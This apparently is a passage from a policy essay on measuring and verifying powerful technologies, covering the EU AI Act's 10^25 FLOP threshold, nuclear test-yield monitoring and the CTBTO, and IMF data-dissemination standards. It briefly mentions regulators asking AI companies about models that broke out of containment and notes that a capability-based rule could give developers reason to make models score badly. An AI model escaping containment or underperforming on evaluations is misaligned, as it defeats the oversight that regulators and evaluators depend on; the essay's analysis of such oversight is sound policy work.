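Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 53 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 50 per cent utilisation. This also gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

As a general rule, the Commission wants companies to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company uses another model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Later training by the same company also counts, so a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in initial training and another 2 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning is over the threshold. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate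 reward models don't count.

In distillation, a developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one, and the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total. A company could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and had much of the parent's capability. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but would first have to find out how capable it was.

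Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the legal threshold.

### Who can check the count

The company holds most of the evidence. Erben and colleagues note that only China's DeepSeek, among companies with recent reasoning models, had shared detailed information about training methods or compute. They propose requiring companies to report both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, since a mismatch could reveal an error, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The Commission lets companies choose one method but requires them to describe it and document their assumptions.

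An undeclared training run is harder to catch. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and making cloud companies identify customers who rent a lot of computing power. They doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without further laws or international agreements. The EU therefore depends on developers' own numbers, as AISI's directors did in their November letter. Unlike AISI, the Commission can fine a company for giving it false information, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

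### Where 10^25 came from

In November 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded to member governments' proposals for defining "high-impact" models by drafting four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Negotiators reached a deal on the whole AI Act the following month.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 floating-point operations as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained on that scale, though OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. By that estimate, the threshold was roughly the amount of computation used to train the largest models of the time.

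Scaling research is good evidence for using compute as a measure, but it doesn't show that serious danger begins at 10^25 FLOP rather than at a third of that or three times as much. Erben and colleagues found no clear answer to where the threshold should be. The JRC had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began studying the technical questions raised by the general-purpose chapter only after the political agreement.

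The Commission explained its reasoning more fully for a lower threshold, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and then settled on 10^23 for models that generate language, images or video. The tenfold change came from the choice of example models, which mattered as much here as the choice of tasks does for a time horizon. Universities and research nonprofits had built several models in the first set, and the Commission decided that the Act wasn't meant to cover models of that kind. The final guidelines list eight models, with compute between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

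### The American figure, ten times higher

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before the European deal. It also set a threshold based on training compute, but at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the figure.

| Rule | Training compute | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
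| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Over 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Published safety framework, if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Safety plans and incident reports |

The model with 400 billion parameters would be covered by the EU's rules but not by California's. The thresholds reflect different aims. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order, so US officials would hear about the next generation as it arrived. The EU wanted rules for models already on sale.

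Europe and the United States informally converged on training compute as the measure, but not on the threshold value. Haas's idea of an epistemic community fits this reasonably well, because a small group of researchers supplies much of the expertise. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the JRC study with three others, runs Epoch AI, and people on both sides of the Atlantic use its estimates of training compute.

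California and New York copied the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 US executive order. California's SB 53, passed nearly two years after the order, even repeats its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". A legislature that worked out its own threshold in 2025, after two years of larger training runs and more efficient methods, would probably have arrived at a different one. Copying gives developers a single figure across several states, but the states' agreement adds no evidence that the figure is right. California's law does require a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

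### How the threshold has aged

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass that threshold in the coming months. Both estimates come from outside the Commission and count models, not companies. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission therefore seems to be concentrating on about as many companies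 as the drafters expected.

Better training methods also increase what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 three years later. A company could then match the leading models of 2023 using an eighth of the threshold.

Computing power used after training is a separate problem. Reasoning models do better when they work on a task for longer, as they did in AISI's simulated networks, and none of that extra computation counts as training. Two models with the same training compute can now achieve very different results, depending on how much their users spend on running them.

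Whether these changes are reasons to raise or lower the threshold depends on its aim. More efficient training is a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because regulators can evaluate only so many models and 10^25 includes older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the figure twice a year. As an alternative, they discuss keeping the threshold at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run.

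The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. But a model that could help a novice make a virus doesn't become safer because a stronger one comes out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for instance by using newer models for defence. That seems more plausible for software, which people can patch quickly, than for biology.

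### What the Commission has done about it

In July 2025 Luca Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member governments in September on plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Because scientists and governments with something to gain both wanted the change, it would be hard to tell from the outcome whose argument persuaded the Commission.

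By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July left the threshold at 10^25. The independent scientific panel that advises on enforcement met on 23 November, and the topics listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* range from cyber risk to loss of control but don't include the threshold.

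The JRC has also published work by outside experts on measures other than compute, though their views don't bind the Commission. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) covers the capabilities themselves. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study, which proposes counting a model's users because a widely used model can affect society on a large scale.

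One possible capability rule would cover any model within ten points of the leading model on a general index like Epoch's. At the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic once measured for its own models, ten points is about nine months of progress. The rule would follow the frontier automatically and account for distillation and better training methods. It would also have problems that a compute threshold avoids. Nobody could apply it before the model existed, a developer might have reason to let its model score badly, and whoever maintained the index could change a company's legal duties by replacing a benchmark.

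### Certainty and drift

The best argument for a legal threshold is that a company can work out in advance whether it has to report, and is then legally required to do so, whereas AISI and METR depend on its consent. The law also applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies had received the Commission's questions. The Commission can therefore get information that the network of AI institutes has no power to demand.

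The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models broke out of containment, and the scientific panel contributed questions. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commons committee that wanted METR's unredacted study from Anthropic had to rely mainly on a letter. The Commission's power comes from the law, and lawmakers could have attached it to a measure other than compute, so this doesn't prove that compute was the right choice.

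Critics object that the figure is too rigid for such a fast-moving field. Formally, the Commission can change it without a new law, exempt models above it and designate models below it. But the figure is still the same as in 2023, despite requests from governments and experts to update it. As a result, companies may have to prepare for duties that a revision would remove.

The growing gap between compute and capability is a more serious problem, because changing the threshold's value would not fix it. A threshold of 10^26 would cover fewer old models, but it would still miss a distilled model and ignore compute used after training. Erben and colleagues reply that compute is the best available proxy before deployment and doesn't need to be perfect, because the Commission can designate the models it misses. This is a good argument for using compute to trigger early notification, but a weaker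 one for using it to decide which finished models need the strictest oversight, since officials can look at test results by then.

The Act leaves room for using both compute and capability tests. A company could notify the Commission before training on the basis of compute, and the Commission could then use capability tests to decide which models keep the full duties and which smaller ones to add. For this to work, companies would need to know which tests count and what scores matter. Bertuzzi reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that in February 2026 the Commission moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities.

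## Nuclear test monitoring before and without a treaty in force

The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on a limit for nuclear test yields before they agreed on how to measure them. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990. For much of the intervening period, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and their suspicion depended heavily on their assumptions about the rock under the test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

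The 150-kiloton limit came out of a bargain within the American government. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on it. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with sparing the American weapons programme than with verification.

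### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. The first to arrive at a distant station are usually P waves, which travel by compressing the rock, much as sound compresses air. Seismologists turn the recording into a magnitude:

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield with a second formula, which they have fitted to explosions of known size. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give two published versions, with the yield Y in kilotons:

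Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 · log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 · log₁₀ Y

For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons. The same recording could therefore be evidence of a test at more than three times the limit or of one very close to it. The Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992, when the dispute was over, and the US government classified its own constants.

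An explosion at the Soviet site looks bigger from a distance than the same explosion in Nevada because the rock under the two sites differs. Nevada lies in a young, geologically active region, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave strongly.

American scientists had good evidence of this by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton test called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Soviet negotiators had provided an earlier hint in 1960, when they reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced a seismic signal equivalent to 5 kilotons in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe them because they gave no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet claim understandable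 given the difference between the sites. Latter's demand for details was also reasonable, and the episode shows that a sound figure can be rejected when the people reporting it don't disclose the evidence.

### The correction for Soviet rock

US agencies kept their formula and subtracted a "bias correction" from the magnitude of each Soviet test. With the slope used for Nevada tests, each 0.1 increase in the correction lowers the estimated yield by about a quarter.

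| Method | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | about 490 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.2 | about 280 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.35 | about 180 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | about 160 kilotons |

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could measure the correction directly, so scientists inferred it. One method compared P waves with surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. For explosions with equally strong surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes at the two countries' sites differed by about 0.3 to 0.4. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also indicated hot rock under the western United States. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reports that government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended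 a larger correction, and that the government increased it several times in a decade. The government set the value by averaging different researchers' estimates.

These revisions changed the estimated size of past explosions, much as METR's revisions changed the time horizons of models that had stayed the same. The stakes were higher here because the estimates supported the Reagan administration's accusation, made to Congress in 1987, that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Suspicious officials could cite the high magnitudes and also the fact that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had become markedly bigger about two years after the signing. Other experts thought the Soviet Union might have moved its large tests there from the Arctic.

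The Office of Technology Assessment found the evidence consistent with Soviet compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts used the same method. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half the estimates above the limit. Using a correction of 0.35, one group of seismologists estimated that the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons, with the largest at 176.

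Officials commonly described the yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which for a 150-kiloton test means a range of 75 to 300 kilotons. Combining methods narrows the range if their errors are independent. With n equally good methods, the factor falls from 2 to 2^(1/√n), about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But if the rock at a test site biases every method in the same direction, averaging the results does not remove that bias.

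Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglect of geology for incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine go further and argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Both had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their work isn't independent of it, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group. Their best evidence is circumstantial. The treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the yield estimates, so the United States went without data that could have improved them.

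### The joint experiment of 1988

The solution was to measure explosions at the test site. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole drilled parallel to the one that held the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable and shortened its electrical length. The rate of shortening gave the yield to within a factor of about 1.3, or 115 to 195 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.

In August and September 1988, Soviet scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion on site in Nevada, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists also recorded both explosions from a distance, so the Americans could for the first time compare the seismic magnitude of a Soviet test with a yield they had measured themselves.

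The experiment directly tested the correction, though with only one explosion at the Soviet site. It couldn't prove that every earlier test had complied. But the calibration could also be applied to old recordings, and the Office of Technology Assessment had noted that a government with violations to hide would have been unlikely to invite one. The correction gained further support in 1989, when Soviet authors published the yields of earlier tests. According to *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, adding those figures hardly changed a formula based on explosions elsewhere, adjusted for geology. Although the Soviet Union had reported the yields itself, they matched estimates that outsiders had made without them.

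Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, as the Senate Intelligence Committee records, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification that September. Better measurement had resolved the stated objection, but not the disagreement over whether to ban all tests, which had divided American politicians from the start.

Before the joint experiment, a private group of American scientists, supported by the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site under an arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They depended on their hosts for access, as METR did at Anthropic, but unlike METR they could compare their recordings with signals that stations abroad were already picking up.

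### Twenty years of rehearsal in Geneva

While the two superpowers argued over yields, seismologists from both blocs were designing a way to share data. Governments had first convened experts on the subject in Geneva in 1958. A British plan there called for 160 to 170 monitoring posts around the world, and the experts then disagreed about how many doubtful events would still need an inspection. The Soviets estimated 20 a year and the Americans 100, and nobody built the system.

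*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a participant's account of what came next. After an expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that a standing group was needed. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Americans, Soviets, East and West Germans, Indians and Japanese took part in its early sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

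The group's task was to specify a network of stations, the communications between them and the centres that would process the data, so it could keep working through long periods when governments weren't negotiating a ban. It divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and size, and would send the full recording only on request. This suited the technology of the 1970s, when the reports went by telex, and meant a country did not have to hand over everything at once.

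| Trial | What the group tried out |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchange of basic measurements, mostly over the world weather service's communication links |
| 1991 | Exchange of full recordings as well, with experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area |
| 1995 to 2000 | A prototype of a single international data centre |

The trials used mainly natural earthquakes. These were convenient because they are frequent, and they let the group practise locating events without accusing anyone.

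When governments negotiated a complete ban, their mandate required them to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute. The third trial began before they agreed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, so they could choose a monitoring system they had seen in operation. The end of the Cold War also did a great deal to bring about the treaty, but because of twenty years of technical work, negotiators didn't have to begin by designing a network.

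### A network that runs without its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

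A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, although the treaty is not in force. Both the commission and the future organisation are known as the CTBTO. The CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. The full plan has 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, plus 16 supporting laboratories. The air samples matter because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear.

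Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, told Kommersant (2026) that stations send their data to Vienna, where the International Data Centre analyses it. All 188 states that have signed the treaty can use the data. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, just after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends data. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. Floyd now puts the threshold at 500 tonnes and doesn't expect it ever to reach zero.

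For tests below the threshold, the treaty relies instead on consultation between states, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspection. None of these is fully available until the treaty enters into force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, at a site where no test had taken place.

The nuclear test monitoring network is good evidence that states will share measurements without a treaty in force, but not that they would do so with no treaty at all, because governments had already agreed on the list of stations and on a body to run them. The data also helps with tsunami warnings and research, which gives states a reason to keep sending it even if they have lost interest in the test ban.

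The system's clearest successes came with North Korea's nuclear tests, all six of which it detected, according to the CTBTO (2026). North Korea announced the tests itself, so hardly anyone disputed that they had happened, and governments argued mainly about their size. After the sixth, in September 2017, South Korea's weather agency measured a magnitude of 5.7 and its defence ministry estimated 50 kilotons. Japan's defence ministry raised its estimate to 160 kilotons after the CTBTO revised its own magnitude to 6.1. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 46 kilotons for a magnitude of 5.7 and 160 for 6.1, so a difference of 0.4 in magnitude is enough to account for the threefold difference in estimated yield.

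### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

An explosion is a harder case when the accused country denies it. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China allegedly hid the explosion by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

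The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this reply as evidence against the charge, in remarks published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that there was very little chance it was anything but an explosion. The station belongs to the CTBTO's own network, as the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports.

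The CTBTO then confirmed that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. This is compatible with its earlier statement, because an event may be too weak to show the features of a nuclear test. But the earlier statement seemed to clear China, and China used it that way. The second was more useful because it reported both what the instruments had recorded and what the organisation could not determine.

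The size of the signal doesn't rule out the American claim. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, although it was fitted to much larger yields at a different site. Liang cites a US National Academies study which found that decoupling can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt, but probably only 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. On the hard-rock figures, the signal could come from a decoupled test of 100 to 200 tonnes. It could equally come from a 5-tonne chemical blast or a small earthquake.

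NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, examined the recording independently. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and no other government had confirmed it when PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared on 17 February.

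The American claim is possible but unproven on the public evidence, and the seismic data doesn't support Yeaw's near-certainty. He said he had looked at additional data, which may be better. The politics don't help to settle the matter, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and China called the accusation a pretext for resuming tests. An inspection might have helped, but VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the CTBTO can't pursue the claim without inspection and consultation powers, and that the claim gets harder to check as years pass.

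The United States has since tried to improve its own ability to detect nuclear blasts. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of test the United States accuses China of conducting.

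### Shared data and separate judgements

Under the treaty, the CTBTO supplies and analyses data, and each state judges for itself what an event was. This makes it easier for rivals to belong to the same system, since China can accept a station's recording without accepting the United States' interpretation of it. It also lets a third party such as NORSAR contribute its own analysis. But it also means the CTBTO can't end a dispute, even when one side claims more than the data can support.

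AI institutes could divide the work in the same way. A joint body would publish test results along with the full test conditions, and each government would decide what they meant for its security. AISI now does both jobs, since it runs the tests and its directors warn the prime minister. That may be efficient within one country, but a foreign government that rejects the warning has a reason to distrust the results too.

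The main obstacle for AI statistics is getting the data. Seismic waves from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan reached Norway without Moscow's consent. A model that a company uses only in-house sends out no comparable signal, and the company can remove the evidence from an outside study, as Anthropic did with METR's. The test-ban treaty reserves inspection as a last resort for a few doubtful events, whereas even a first measurement of an unreleased AI model requires that level of access.

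Yield is a physical quantity with a true value, which scientists can measure from radioactive debris to within about 10 per cent, so a joint experiment could do much to settle the dispute over the correction. AI evaluators have a similar problem in converting success on test tasks into success at real work, the point on which Naam challenged METR. They could calibrate this conversion by running the same model on METR's tasks and on a sample of a company's real projects, with outsiders judging both. The company would have to let them in, as the Soviet Union did in 1988. Evaluators would also have to repeat the exercise for new models, whereas the correction for Nevada remains valid because the temperature of the rock there has hardly changed.

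## Economic statistics, the IMF's voluntary standard and two failures

Foreign seismologists can measure a nuclear test from a distance, but anyone who wants to know Argentina's inflation rate or Mexico's currency reserves mostly has to rely on the government's own figures, and the government often gains from flattering ones. AI companies are in the same position when they report how much of their research AI does. Economic statisticians have worked on this problem for much longer, with mixed results.

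### Shared definitions with little treaty law

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, depends on many conventions. Statisticians leave out unpaid housework but count the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their homes. Countries mostly make the same choices because they follow the System of National Accounts, a manual that the UN first published in 1953 and now issues with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission. Most countries have no treaty duty to follow the manual, but EU law requires member states to follow the EU's own version.

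A new edition of the System of National Accounts can change a country's GDP without any change in its economy. The 2008 edition reclassified spending on research and development as investment, which added about 2.5 per cent to American GDP when US statisticians adopted it in 2013. They also recalculated GDP for earlier decades so that growth rates stayed comparable. AI evaluators who change their methods can re-test old models only if they can still run them.

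The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which aren't legally binding either, deal with who decides on methods. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. They call on statistical agencies to choose methods on professional grounds alone, publish their sources and methods, give everyone equal access to the statistics, and keep data on individual people and firms confidential. Agencies may also comment publicly when someone misuses a figure. For example, techUK turned a British estimate for cyber tasks into a claim about all frontier AI.

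### What Mexico's crisis changed

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso, and investors who had not realised how far its dollar reserves had fallen rushed to pull their money out. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evolution of Data Activities at the IMF* concludes that the crisis showed the importance of timely figures on reserves and central bank balance sheets. In April 1995 the ministers who advise the IMF asked it to set standards for publishing economic data. According to the IMF (1996), the aim was to reduce surprises for markets and help policymakers.

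The IMF approved the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in March 1996 for countries that have or want access to international capital markets. It added a less demanding system for other countries in 1997. With better data, investors might have reacted to Mexico's debt problems earlier and less violently, though Mexico would still have had the debts.

### What a subscriber must do

Subscription is voluntary. A government first sends IMF staff its metadata (a description of how it compiles each statistic), a draft web page for its latest figures, and a calendar of release dates. The staff compare its practices with the standard and identify what has to change. The country can subscribe only when they are satisfied, and its subscription begins on the day its metadata appears on the IMF's public bulletin board. It must then follow the rules, but it can leave at any time by notifying the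 IMF's managing director. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), with amendments up to 2022, gives the rules and deadlines.

| Statistic | Frequency | Deadline after the period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Official reserves | Monthly | One week |
| Consumer prices | Monthly | One month |
| Central government budget | Monthly | One month |
| Goods trade | Monthly | Eight weeks |
| GDP | Quarterly | One quarter |
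| External debt | Quarterly | One quarter |

The IMF allows some flexibility, such as later publication for a limited number of categories, but none for reserves or external debt.

Subscribers must announce release dates in advance and publish the figures to everyone at once. A minister who wants to hold back a bad inflation figure until after an election would have to miss a date that investors already know. Governments must also disclose which officials see the figures early, label ministers' comments as theirs, and warn users before a major change of method.

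The IMF has added to the list after later crises. *The Special Data Dissemination Standard* (IMF, 2007) explains that the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998 led to new requirements on foreign currency liquidity and external debt. After the global financial crisis, the IMF created a stricter tier, SDDS Plus, with more data on financial companies. Both times it asked for the figures that would have helped in the crisis just past, and AI regulators may well do the same.

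### Slow penalties and late data

IMF staff monitor publication electronically and issue a public report on each subscriber every year. Formal penalties take much longer. If a country stops publishing monthly inflation data, staff discuss the problem with its officials for three months before starting a formal procedure. After another three months, the matter goes to the country's representative on the IMF's board, and three months later to its finance minister or central bank governor. A public note can follow up to three months after that. About a year can pass before the note appears, and another year before the board considers removing the country.

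Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, turned the annual reports into a punctuality score. If L is the number of days allowed and d the delay, then

score = 100 · (L − d) / L

Consumer price data are due within 30 days, so a figure that comes six days late scores 80. Between 2006 and 2023 the monthly average score across subscribers ranged from 92 to 99. It has been lower since about 2017, and it tends to fall in crises, when users need the data most. Quast suggests that tight budgets for statistics explain part of the decline.

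Membership grew from 34 countries when the bulletin board opened in 1996 to 64 in March 2007 and 78 at the end of 2023. China joined in 2015. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined in September 2024 (CE Report, *Bosnia and Herzegovina embraces IMF’s data standards*, 2024). Mauritius became the 32nd country in the stricter tier in March 2026 (IMF, *Mauritius Adheres to the International Monetary Fund’s Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus*, 2026).

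### Whether openness lowers the cost of borrowing

Cheaper loans would give governments a selfish reason to subscribe. Researchers have mostly studied the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Cady (2004), an IMF working paper, compared new foreign-currency bonds from several emerging economies and estimated that spreads fell by about 75 basis points after a country subscribed to the SDDS. In the published version, *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?* (Cady, 2005), the estimate was about 55 points, or close to 20 per cent. On a $1 billion bond, that would save $5.5 million a year. *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (Cady and Pellechio, 2006) covered 26 countries and found that spreads fell by about 50 points for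 the SDDS and 20 for the less demanding system.

These results may partly reflect the kind of country that subscribes. A government that can satisfy the IMF's staff probably has a competent civil service, and it may also be repairing its budget. Investors would reward both. Comparing a country with itself before and after subscription removes the effect of its permanent advantages, but not of other reforms made in the same years. The smaller discount for the weaker system is consistent with a real effect of openness, but also with stronger countries choosing the stricter standard.

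*Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads* (Moretti, 2012) covers 18 emerging economies and two kinds of IMF report, not the SDDS itself. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in spreads for countries that published a report with the change for countries that didn't. Publishing the IMF's regular reports on a country's economy had a negligible effect, while publishing its reports on how well a country observed international standards lowered spreads by nearly 30 points between 1999 and 2007. The design assumes that spreads in both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. On this evidence, subscription probably made borrowing cheaper, but by less than Cady first estimated.

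### Argentina's false inflation rate

The IMF listed Argentina among the first 34 subscribers. In January 2007, after inflation had passed 12 per cent, the Argentine government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Officials had already tried to identify the shops where INDEC collected prices, according to Cavallo's slides *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021). Statisticians keep the names of these shops confidential, much as AI evaluators keep test tasks private, because someone who knows the sample can change it and leave everything else alone.

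Official inflation stayed below 9.7 per cent during 2007, while surveys of expected inflation reached 30 per cent by the end of the year. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, describes a way to check the official rate without the government's help. From October 2007 to March 2011 software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the prices on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day. For each category of goods, such as milk, Cavallo took the geometric mean of the day's price changes:

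R = (∏ pₜ / pₜ₋₁)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is a product's price today, pₜ₋₁ its price yesterday, and n the number of products. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, averaged the categories using official weights where he could, and compared the result with official figures for the same kinds of goods.

| Country | Average annual inflation online | Official average |
|---|---|---|
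| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

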